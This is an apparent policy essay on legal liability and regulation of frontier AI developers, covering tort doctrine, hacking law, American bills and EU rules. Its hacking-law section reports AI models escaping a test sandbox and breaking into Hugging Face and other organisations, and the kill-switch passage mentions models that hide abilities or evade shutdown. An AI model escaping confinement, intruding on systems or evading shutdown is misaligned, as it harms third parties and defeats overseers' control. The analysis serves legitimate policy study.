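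The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that an executive of the security company Dragos told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that an AI model had already guided an attacker into the control network of a water facility. The attack involved more than 2,800 attempts to break in with login credentials.

### Duty and the attacker's crime

People generally owe a duty of care to anyone whom their conduct foreseeably puts at risk of physical injury. The developer's best reply is that a criminal caused this injury. Courts are wary of holding businesses liable for their customers' crimes. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether buyers have valid driving licences.

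Ramakrishnan thinks some limit of this kind is necessary for AI. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack and steals from a crypto wallet. Making the developer pay for that theft would discourage useful teaching. But he calls it indefensible to say developers should never be liable for misuse.

Terrorism cases show when courts might let victims sue companies over attacks committed by others. After the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995, federal appeals courts rejected claims against makers of fertiliser products, partly because the bombers' crimes broke the chain of causation. But in 2003 a federal judge let victims of the September 11 attacks proceed against airlines, airport security companies and Boeing. Fertiliser makers sell an ordinary product and have no special role in stopping bombers, whereas airport screening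 exists to stop hijackers.

A developer that tests its model for hacking skills and promises safeguards against attackers looks more like the airlines. A crime doesn't excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because of the danger of that crime. If the safety documents listed attacks on power grids as a risk, the family could use them to show that the developer had foreseen the danger.

### Proving carelessness

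The family has a good argument on breach, since the tests were worth their cost. But the evidence is in the developer's files, and the family would need lawyers to obtain it and experts to explain it. Plaintiffs in smaller cases have found, or at least alleged, such evidence. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him, claims that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week.

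The cost of this work can discourage victims from suing, or push them to settle for less. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", under which a jury could find a developer negligent if its model clearly malfunctioned, without other evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would make the developer prove it was careful. Courts already allow a similar inference when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, since that rarely happens unless somebody has been careless.

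He suggests several ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, whether it violated society's clear expectations of safety, or whether it went against the developer's specific intentions for the model.

The doctrine would help most when a model acts alone. An agent that attacked the grid without instructions would have malfunctioned under every one of those definitions. The doctrine would help less when the model follows an attacker's instructions. If the developer had trained the model to refuse such requests and it complied anyway, the family could point to that as a malfunction. But an attacker might divide the work into harmless-looking questions about industrial software, and a model that answered them would not have clearly malfunctioned. The family would then have to prove carelessness in the usual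 way.

### Proving that the carelessness caused the blackout

Causation could defeat the family's claim even if the developer was plainly careless. The tests would have cut the risk of a release leading to a blackout from 2% to 1%, preventing only half of the blackouts. A civil court requires the family to show that the carelessness more likely than not caused the harm, so on these figures alone the family loses. If the tests would have cut the risk to 0.8%, they would have prevented 60% of blackouts, and the developer would owe full damages.

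This weakens the earlier case for negligence as a deterrent, because the comparison with strict liability assumed that a careless developer would pay whenever a catastrophe happened. If courts relied only on such statistics, a developer could skip any precaution that would at most halve a risk and expect to pay nothing. Strict liability avoids this problem because victims need only show that the model caused the harm.

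Ramakrishnan reports a related objection from Weil, that a victim who proves a developer skipped some tests must also prove that those tests would have led it to withhold the model or add safeguards. In practice, the family would look for evidence about the particular attack. If the skipped tests included the technique the attacker used, the chance that they would have prevented the blackout could be far above 50%. Courts also sometimes let a jury infer causation when an accident is the kind that the skipped precaution is meant to prevent.

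Some scholars worry that courts can't judge AI developers because nobody can trace a model's decisions through its billions of numbers. Ramakrishnan replies that courts judge human error without understanding the brain, and that they can look at a developer's policies, release decisions and accident rates. This is a good answer on breach, but opacity is still a problem for causation, because the jury has to decide how the model would have behaved if its developer had tested or trained it differently.

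The family must also show that the attacker needed this model. If three other companies offered equally good ones, the developer would argue that the blackout would have happened anyway.

### Which losses count, and who shares the blame

The family can recover for the death, and a household whose pipes froze and burst can recover for the damage. A shop whose only loss was four days of sales probably can't. On the same principle, the California Supreme Court in 2019 rejected claims by businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles suburb.

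Suppose only $2 billion of the blackout's $5 billion cost is the kind of loss courts compensate. Then, even under strict liability, the tests would save the developer only $20 million in expected damages, which is no more than the tests cost.

Negligence law has the same gap when an AI agent does something that would be an obvious wrong if a person did it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. The customer has lost only money, so the developer probably owed no duty of care. The customer can't sue the agent either, because it is not a legal person. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do what the law forbids people to do. That would help the defrauded customer but not necessarily the shop, since even a human attacker might not be liable to every business that lost sales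 in a blackout.

The jury may also divide the blame between the developer and the criminal. States differ on whether a careless defendant must pay the share of a criminal who can't pay. If the developer had to pay only its own share and the jury set that at 10%, it would owe $200 million of the $2 billion. But juries don't always blame the criminal most. In 2005, a New York jury assigned 68% of the fault for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing to the Port Authority, the building's owner, and 32% to the bombers. The state's highest court later overturned the verdict because the Port Authority had governmental immunity, a defence that a private developer would not have.

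Often an attacker reaches the developer's model through another business, which may have built the model into a security product, changed its instructions or failed to check who was using it. Ramakrishnan describes a university that carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases and harms a patient. He would hold the university liable, but not the developer, unless the developer had some reason to expect carelessness. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Eastland it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

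A 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents defendants from arguing that they are not liable because an AI system acted autonomously. Victims must still prove every part of their claim.

### Why hacking law fits autonomous agents badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without permission and lets some victims sue for their losses. The attacker in the grid case clearly broke this law. The law is much harder to apply when nobody told the AI to attack.

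That happened in July 2026. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) recounts that OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned down. It had confined them to a sandbox, a closed test environment with a single link to the outside. The models found a flaw in that link, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, taking about 17,000 actions in under two days. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a rogue agent may have no malicious intent and may simply be pursuing its assigned goal by methods nobody authorised.

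One part of the hacking law requires only recklessness about the damage. Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors could use it against a company that deliberately disabled safeguards and left a route to the internet. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers.

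But this provision still requires intentional access. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, even if he didn't mean to damage them, whereas OpenAI meant its models to stay in the sandbox. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that running such a risky test amounted to intending the break-in, and no court has decided that question. The argument would be harder against Anthropic, which had told its models they had no internet access. They broke into three organisations after a configuration mistake left test environments connected to the internet.

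Hugging Face could not avoid the problem by alleging that the model was badly designed, because the Act does not allow civil suits under it for negligent software design.

The Trump administration nevertheless relies on existing law. Eastland reports that the administration's AI task force warned developers on 9 October to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not say what would happen if they didn't. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told the Senate hearing that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices could apply to rogue agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

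### Products and abnormally dangerous activities

The family might avoid the problems of a negligence claim by arguing that the model was a defective product. Their best precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son formed an intense attachment to one of its characters and died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about defects in its design but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision, and it does not bind other courts.

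Its distinction between design and ideas matters for an AI-assisted attack. If the model merely told the attacker about weaknesses in the grid's software, the developer would argue that information caused the harm. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), readers who had eaten poisonous mushrooms sued the publisher of a mushroom guide, and an appeals court rejected their product liability claim. The family would have a better argument if the model had acted as an agent and sent commands to the grid itself. They could also focus on missing safeguards, such as monitoring accounts for signs of an attack.

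Products liability also focuses especially on consumers, which Ramakrishnan thinks could distort a jury's reasoning when other people are at risk. In the grid case, the consumer was the attacker and the product did just what he wanted, while the patient on the ventilator had never used the product.

A more ambitious argument is that developing frontier AI is abnormally dangerous, like blasting. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that many courts consult, an activity counts as abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

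Ramakrishnan expects courts to resist applying this rule. They have usually applied it to people who use dangerous things rather than to sellers, even gun sellers. It will also become harder to call such development uncommon as more companies build models that can hack. The small number of frontier developers may not help the family, because the *Restatement* treats electricity wires and gas mains as common even where a single company runs them.

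Courts could apply strict liability only to a model's most dangerous abilities, but they would have to decide which abilities qualify. Suppose one model can attack infrastructure by itself, another can find flaws in complicated software, and a third can find flaws in simple software. Ramakrishnan argues that the only sensible way to distinguish these abilities is to compare their risks and benefits, which negligence law already does.

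Weil defends strict liability by arguing that some dangers come from behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent. If no precaution would have helped, he argues, a court can't call the developer careless for failing to take one. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer responded to a claim about its model's dangerous behaviour by saying that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead argue that they took reasonable precautions.

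He is probably right that such a defence would go badly with a jury if a chatbot had encouraged a child's suicide. After a catastrophe, however, the developer could say that its model had helped millions of people, that every competitor had released something similar, and that the risk had looked like one in a million. A jury might find the release reasonable, in which case the victims would receive nothing under negligence law.

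### Harm from internal tests and released weights

Some of the most dangerous models may never reach customers. Developers use them internally to write code, do research and monitor other models. Products liability probably doesn't cover this use, since the developer hasn't sold or distributed the model, but negligence law does.

The case for strict liability is also stronger here than after a public release. The developer carries out the dangerous activity itself, so the objection about sellers does not apply. If the model escaped by itself, the developer also cannot argue that a criminal intervened. English courts developed the modern form of strict liability in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), after water escaped from a mill owner's reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine.

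Victims may not know what happened to them. Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked days before OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders. Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review old test records, and two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions.

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, creates the opposite problem because the developer gives up control. Anyone with a copy can run the model privately, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't recall it. 葉 reports that Mindgard, a British security company, got Kimi K3, a model with published weights from China's Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about terrorist plots, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

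Victims of an attack planned with an open-weight model could argue that releasing it was careless because the developer should have expected people to remove the safeguards. A court would weigh that danger against the benefits of release, such as tools for defenders and independent safety research. Products liability may not apply if the developer gave the weights away.

Proof is also harder when attackers run a model at home, because that may leave no record that they used it, whereas a developer can log what they do on its own servers. Ramakrishnan notes that this rewards developers for choosing the riskier kind of release. He argues that strict liability strengthens this incentive, because a negligence rule at least lets a jury hold the choice of release against the developer.

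### What the American bills would change

Legislators can remove several of the obstacles in the family's way, and the bills differ in which ones they remove.

| Proposal | Standard for developers | Who can sue or prosecute | Covered harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Reasonable care | State attorney general | Chiefly mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | Penalties, damages, court orders |
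| AI LEAD Act (introduced in 2025) | Reasonable care, and strict liability for defects | Individuals, federal and state attorneys general | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional | Damages, court orders, legal fees; federal civil penalties |
| Hawley-Murphy bill (introduced in 2026) | Reasonable safeguards against hacking | Prosecutors, and victims in civil suits | Hacking damage | Criminal penalties and damages |
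| CLAIM Act (draft of 2026) | Liability even with reasonable care | People harmed by a developer's AI | Harm caused by AI agents | Damages |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill (2026) | Strict liability | Victims | Harm above its thresholds for catastrophe | Damages |

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. Developers would have had to take reasonable care against severe harm and be able to shut their models down. The penalty for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that would be $10 million, half the cost of the tests in the grid example. The attorney general could also have sought damages and acted against an imminent threat to public safety before anyone was hurt. Governor Gavin Newsom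 vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them in risky settings.

The *AI LEAD Act*, proposed by Senators Durbin and Hawley, would treat every AI system as a product. The bill would help the dead patient's family because it covers misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee, and its definition of a design includes a model's unexpected skills. Under a rule close to the malfunction doctrine, a court could also infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects usually cause, as long as other causes were not solely responsible.

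The bill also covers purely financial losses. Its headings refer to harm to businesses, but its list of those who may sue includes only individuals, groups of individuals and public officials. A company such as Hugging Face therefore apparently could not sue for lost sales, though the owner of an unincorporated shop apparently could.

Under the bill, a business that uses a model would be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the model or intentionally misused it. It would also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the money. This would help people harmed by a foreign model. Foreign developers would have to name an American representative to receive lawsuits before they could deploy their systems in the United States.

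The bill excuses a developer from strict liability if a business's substantial modification alone caused the harm, but a modification counts only if the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate it. Developers know that people remove safeguards from models with published weights, so this exception might rarely protect them. The bill is less suited to harm from internal tests, because its rules on design defects refer to a product's condition when the developer sold or distributed it.

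The bill would apply even to harm that happened before it became law, according to Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. That could help existing victims, but it can't deter anything a developer has already done.

Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the Hawley-Murphy bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would address the gap in hacking law by making both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. According to 葉, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards.

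Hawley spoke of "reckless" design when he announced his plans, but the bill's "should have known" standard is closer to negligence. That makes it a stronger deterrent, because prosecutors would not have to prove what a developer was thinking. It is also an unusually low standard for a crime, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. OpenAI would be an obvious target in a case like the Hugging Face attack, because it was testing the models for exactly this ability. The dispute would be over whether its sandbox was a reasonable safeguard.

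Trahan's draft goes further for victims. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Because the draft would hold even careful developers responsible, the family in the grid case would not have to show that the developer should have run the tests or that the tests would have worked. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* notes that the Senate Commerce Committee's top Democrat published a separate plan for catastrophic risks on the same day as Trahan's.

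The Future of Life Institute's model bill would do the same, but only for catastrophes. A smaller attack using the same model might fall below the bill's thresholds, leaving its victims to rely on ordinary tort law. Strict liability also would not help victims who could not tell whose model the attacker had used.

Both Senate bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless Congress passes them first or members introduce them again.

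### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which imposes strict liability for software, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

The directive makes all of this easier to prove. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, victims need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the developer's liability to the victim, so a developer whose defective model helped an attacker could not deduct the attacker's share from the victim's compensation.

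But only people can claim, not companies, and the directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, lost data and damage to private property. After a European blackout, the ventilator patient's family would have a claim, but the utility with ruined equipment and the shop with no customers would not. Developers of free and open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside commercial activity. A developer can also escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence. Developers would surely raise this defence for the unpredictable behaviour that worries Weil.

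The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled some of these gaps. It would have covered claims based on fault, including claims by companies. If a developer had breached a duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. That would have made it easier to prove causation when tests prevent only half of all blackouts. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, leaving such claims to each country's law.

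### Can a court act before the harm?

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity.

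Courts can order people to stop a dangerous activity before it injures anyone, but they usually want proof that serious harm is probable. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court made a company close a hazardous-waste site and dig up the waste because injury to the neighbours was highly likely. A 1% chance of a $50 billion catastrophe would fail this test. One of the judges suggested a rule better suited to AI, under which a court would require a lower probability of harm if the possible harm is severe.

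California's unfair competition law gives the nonprofits another basis for suing, since some courts decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing its harm against its usefulness. The law also lets courts order a company to stop the practice. But private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of it. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to fight the practice, so the nonprofits may be able to meet it.

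Persuading a judge to stop the industry will be much harder. The executives' warnings are evidence that the companies know of a danger, but they don't establish how likely it is or which model would cause it. California courts can also decline to decide such cases when they raise complicated questions of economic policy. If the nonprofits won, the judge would have to decide, without a staff of engineers, which models count as the most advanced and what evidence of safety would let work resume.

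## What can rules set in advance do that lawsuits cannot, and where do they fail?

A regulator can employ the engineers that a judge lacks, and it can act before anyone gets hurt. It doesn't have to prove that a skipped test caused a particular death, whereas failing to prove this could defeat the family's claim in the grid example. It can also inspect models that a developer uses only inside the company.

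### From publishing a plan to stopping a model

The mildest rules require disclosure. A developer must publish its plan for finding and limiting dangers, and report what it found in each new model. Customers, insurers, journalists and prosecutors can then compare its conduct with its promises. The developer in the grid case would have had to explain how it tested its model's hacking skills, and publishing a plan with only two days of testing might have embarrassed it. But a developer can comply with these rules even if its plan is weak, as long as it publishes the plan honestly.

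A law can go further and require tests for particular dangers. The developer then has to look for those dangers, although its own staff still run the tests and interpret the results. Outside auditors take over part of that judgement. If a developer promised two days of tests and ran them, auditors who check only compliance would pass it, but auditors who also judge whether the plan is adequate could object that two days is too short.

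Under approval regulation, a developer can't proceed until it has shown that its model is safe. In the aviation-style scheme of *Certified Safe*, the developer would give the regulator a timetable, a forecast of the model's abilities and a security plan before training a very large model. During training, the developer and regulator would agree on a list of requirements, and the developer would plan an experiment for each. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results and set conditions for release. The developer would lose sales every day until it finished the tests, so it would have a strong reason to do them promptly.

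Requiring approval also delays safe models. In the $50 billion example, the testing programme costs $200 million and reduces expected harm by $500 million, a net benefit of $300 million. Suppose a review ensures that the developer runs the tests but delays the release of a model worth $10 million a day to society. The review is then worthwhile only if the delay is shorter than 30 days.

A regulator can be given the power to halt a model that is already in training or in use. It can then leave most models alone, but it has to notice the danger in time.

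### The rules that exist now

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require disclosure. Both laws place their heaviest duties on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. SB 53 makes these companies follow the safety frameworks they publish, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safety or require outside audits. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that Illinois has also passed a frontier safety bill.

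The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must then test the model and reduce the risks it finds. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model directly or through outside experts, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

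| Rules | Main duties | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents | California's attorney general |
| RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with a new state office to oversee developers | New York's attorney general |
| EU AI Act, enforceable for these models since August 2026 | Test models, including by simulated attack, reduce systemic risks, secure the models, report serious incidents | European Commission |
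| White House accord of September 2026 | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | None |

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, gives the dates they agreed on in December. Each company is to form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by that date.

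Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time and learn nothing from the audit for a year. The accord may still help the public notice if a company breaks a promise, but TechSpot reports that the accord is only "morally binding".

### What Congress has considered

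The main House proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, developed it from their June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Trahan's office, describes the draft's compulsory safety frameworks, licensed auditors and fines of up to $1 million a day. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

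The FRONTIER Act would impose more duties on bigger developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, sets out three tiers, with revenue and AI spending counted over the previous three years.

| Developer that has trained, or begun training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Duties, in addition to those in the rows above |
|---|---|
| Any size | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
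| Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, pass a yearly compliance audit, join a public register |
| Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed private assessor to judge whether the company's precautions are adequate |

The assessors could see unredacted records at any time. If they found an imminent risk of catastrophe, they would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The secretary could renew a final order only after finding that the danger remained. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

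Anthropic's draft would also have evaluators report such dangers within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, but it reverses the sequence. TechSpot reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could block a model. This requirement protects developers from hasty decisions by officials. It also gives a dangerous model more time to act, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in under two days. Judges can issue emergency orders quickly, but only if the department already has its evidence. Anthropic has since said that it will revise the draft.

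The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials act on smaller warnings. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that it would let the homeland security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a model that hid its abilities or tried to evade shutdown. At least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage could also justify an order. Developers would have to build the means to obey. The bill also calls for responses that vary with the severity of the incident, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). A kill switch would work only on copies that the developer controlled, so it could not stop a stolen model or one with published weights.

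Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the government could also block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court. Three days later, in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Rozen added that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. This would resemble negligence law, except that a careless developer would break the law even if no accident had happened.

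It would also share one of negligence law's problems. A developer that is very unsure of the standard may take too little care, as Kolstad and colleagues showed, and Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable". The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and disagreed about who should run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. President Trump had already suggested that existing law was enough. The House bills face the same January 2027 deadline as the Senate liability bills.

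Officials have restricted models even without these laws. Politico reported in July that the White House had abruptly limited new releases by OpenAI and Anthropic over security concerns. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe only through the act's emergency orders. Developers would gain clearer rules and a right to a hearing, but if the commerce secretary wrongly decided not to act, no other federal official could step in.

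### How much do the fines deter?

The table compares the largest fines with the revenue of a hypothetical developer that takes in $50 billion a year, a fraction of what Google's parent company earns. The last column shows when those fines would reach $200 million, the cost of the testing programme, if the regulator were certain to catch the developer.

| Law or bill | Largest fine | Share of annual revenue | When fines reach $200 million |
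|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.002% | After 200 violations |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | Up to 0.006% per violation | After 68 violations |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more | 3%, or $1.5 billion | After one violation |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | $1 million per violation per day | 0.7% for one violation lasting a year | After 200 days |
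| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | $10 million per violation per day | 1.8% for defying a 90-day order | After 20 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $20 million per day | 15% for a year | After 10 days |

The American state fines are too small to deter carelessness on their own. A developer that promised the testing programme in its framework and then skipped it would save $200 million and risk a $1 million fine under SB 53. Prosecutors might count each missing test as a separate violation, but they would need 200 violations for the fines to match the savings. The company's main reasons to comply are the bad publicity, the likelihood of stricter laws and the possibility that victims could use its broken promise against it in court.

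Only the European fine is large enough on its own to make skipping the programme unprofitable. At $1.5 billion, it would do so if the chance of getting caught were above about 13%. But $1.5 billion is the maximum, and the Commission has to fit the fine to the seriousness of the violation.

The power to suspend a model can matter more than any of these fines. If the developer expected a new model to earn $20 million a day in profit, a 90-day suspension would cost it $1.8 billion, nine times the cost of the programme. The developer would therefore gain by running the tests if they reduced the chance of a suspension by more than 11 percentage points, whatever it believed about the chance of a catastrophe.

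The same developer could profit by defying a FRONTIER Act order if the only penalty were $10 million a day. The bill therefore makes wilful violations a crime. A prison sentence affects executives personally, and the company can't treat it as a cost of business.

### Can regulators know enough?

A regulator that threatens to stop models needs to know which ones to stop. Developers know their own systems better than the regulator does, and they can pay engineers far more than a government usually can. The Great American AI Act draft tried to narrow this gap by letting the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation exceed normal federal pay and by giving it $100 million a year, half the cost of one testing programme in the example.

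The FRONTIER Act would give much of the work to a new under secretary, who would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the bill establishes the office in a single line of its definitions. A new agency that lacks staff would probably copy the developers' methods, at least at first. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would instead have scientists at the national laboratories test the most powerful models.

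Private auditors offer another source of expertise, but a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Economists led by Esther Duflo studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were far less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

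The American proposals don't go that far. Anthropic's draft lets developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't affect the evaluators' independence. The FRONTIER Act would require each of the largest developers to hire its own assessor. But it would also forbid false statements in reports and have Congress's watchdog review the assessors' independence every year. The earlier draft would have protected licensed auditors from claims for losses caused by a model they had approved, so an auditor that missed a danger would mainly have risked losing its licence.

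Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed giving private regulators a larger role. A government would set the safety results it wanted and license competing companies to write and enforce the detailed rules. Developers would have to buy regulation from one of these companies. Private regulators could attract better engineers than a public agency can afford, but the system works only if the government can tell when a regulator is too lenient. A clean record is weak evidence that a regulator is strict enough to prevent rare catastrophes, because one that let a developer run a 1% annual risk would still have about a 90% chance of seeing no disaster in ten years.

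Courts, like regulators, lack technical knowledge, and a jury deciding a negligence claim has to judge the same technical choices. The jury has hindsight, but a regulator can examine every large developer, including those that no one has sued.

### Rules that go out of date

Legislators often act only after a disaster. *Certified Safe* describes how an American company sold a liquid medicine in 1937 after testing its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The following year, Congress required evidence of safety for new drugs but gave officials only 60 days to reject one. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the limit to 180 days.

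AI rules can become outdated quickly, especially those that identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. If better methods cut the computing power needed to reach the same abilities by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. That is far below the American threshold, so the rules would no longer apply to the model even though it would be just as dangerous.

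The European Commission can change its threshold and apply its rules to a model that falls below it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could only raise the thresholds. Raising them would exempt harmless models as computing became cheaper, but Congress would have to pass another law to cover smaller models that had become dangerous.

Regulating the company rather than the model avoids part of this problem. Ramakrishnan and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed in 2025 that rules should apply to companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development. A company's spending is easier to measure than a model's danger, and a regulator could examine the company's security, internal experiments and decision-making without waiting for a particular release. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, uses spending for its upper tiers and counts money spent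 on training, security and evaluation, however the company records it in its accounts.

But the bill also requires a minimum revenue for those tiers, and a company can do dangerous research before it sells anything. *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions SSI, a start-up worth about $32 billion. Such a company would not have to publish a safety framework while its revenue was $50 million or less, even if it had spent billions of investors' money. It could still receive an emergency order if it had begun training a large enough model. A test based on spending alone would close this gap but would miss a small team that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

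Negligence law adapts more easily than rules set in advance, because what counts as "reasonable care" can change without a new statute as developers find better precautions. But by the time a court decides a case, the developer may have replaced the model involved. An agency can publish guidance as soon as it learns of a new danger.

### Companies that influence their own rules

The way these laws work lends some support to Treasury Secretary Bessent's warning about regulatory capture. Developers write their own frameworks under SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act would have them incorporate widely accepted industry methods. If every large company tested too little, that could become the accepted method. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations in asking the Senate to let the government, not the companies,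 set binding standards. They also want compulsory, independent audits.

Companies could also use strict rules to keep out competitors. Applying the heaviest duties only to very large companies reduces this danger, since a start-up that has spent $50 million on AI would face few of the costs that Google would. But a regulator that oversees only a handful of companies is more likely to be too lenient with them, because it may depend on them for information and its staff may hope to work for them later.

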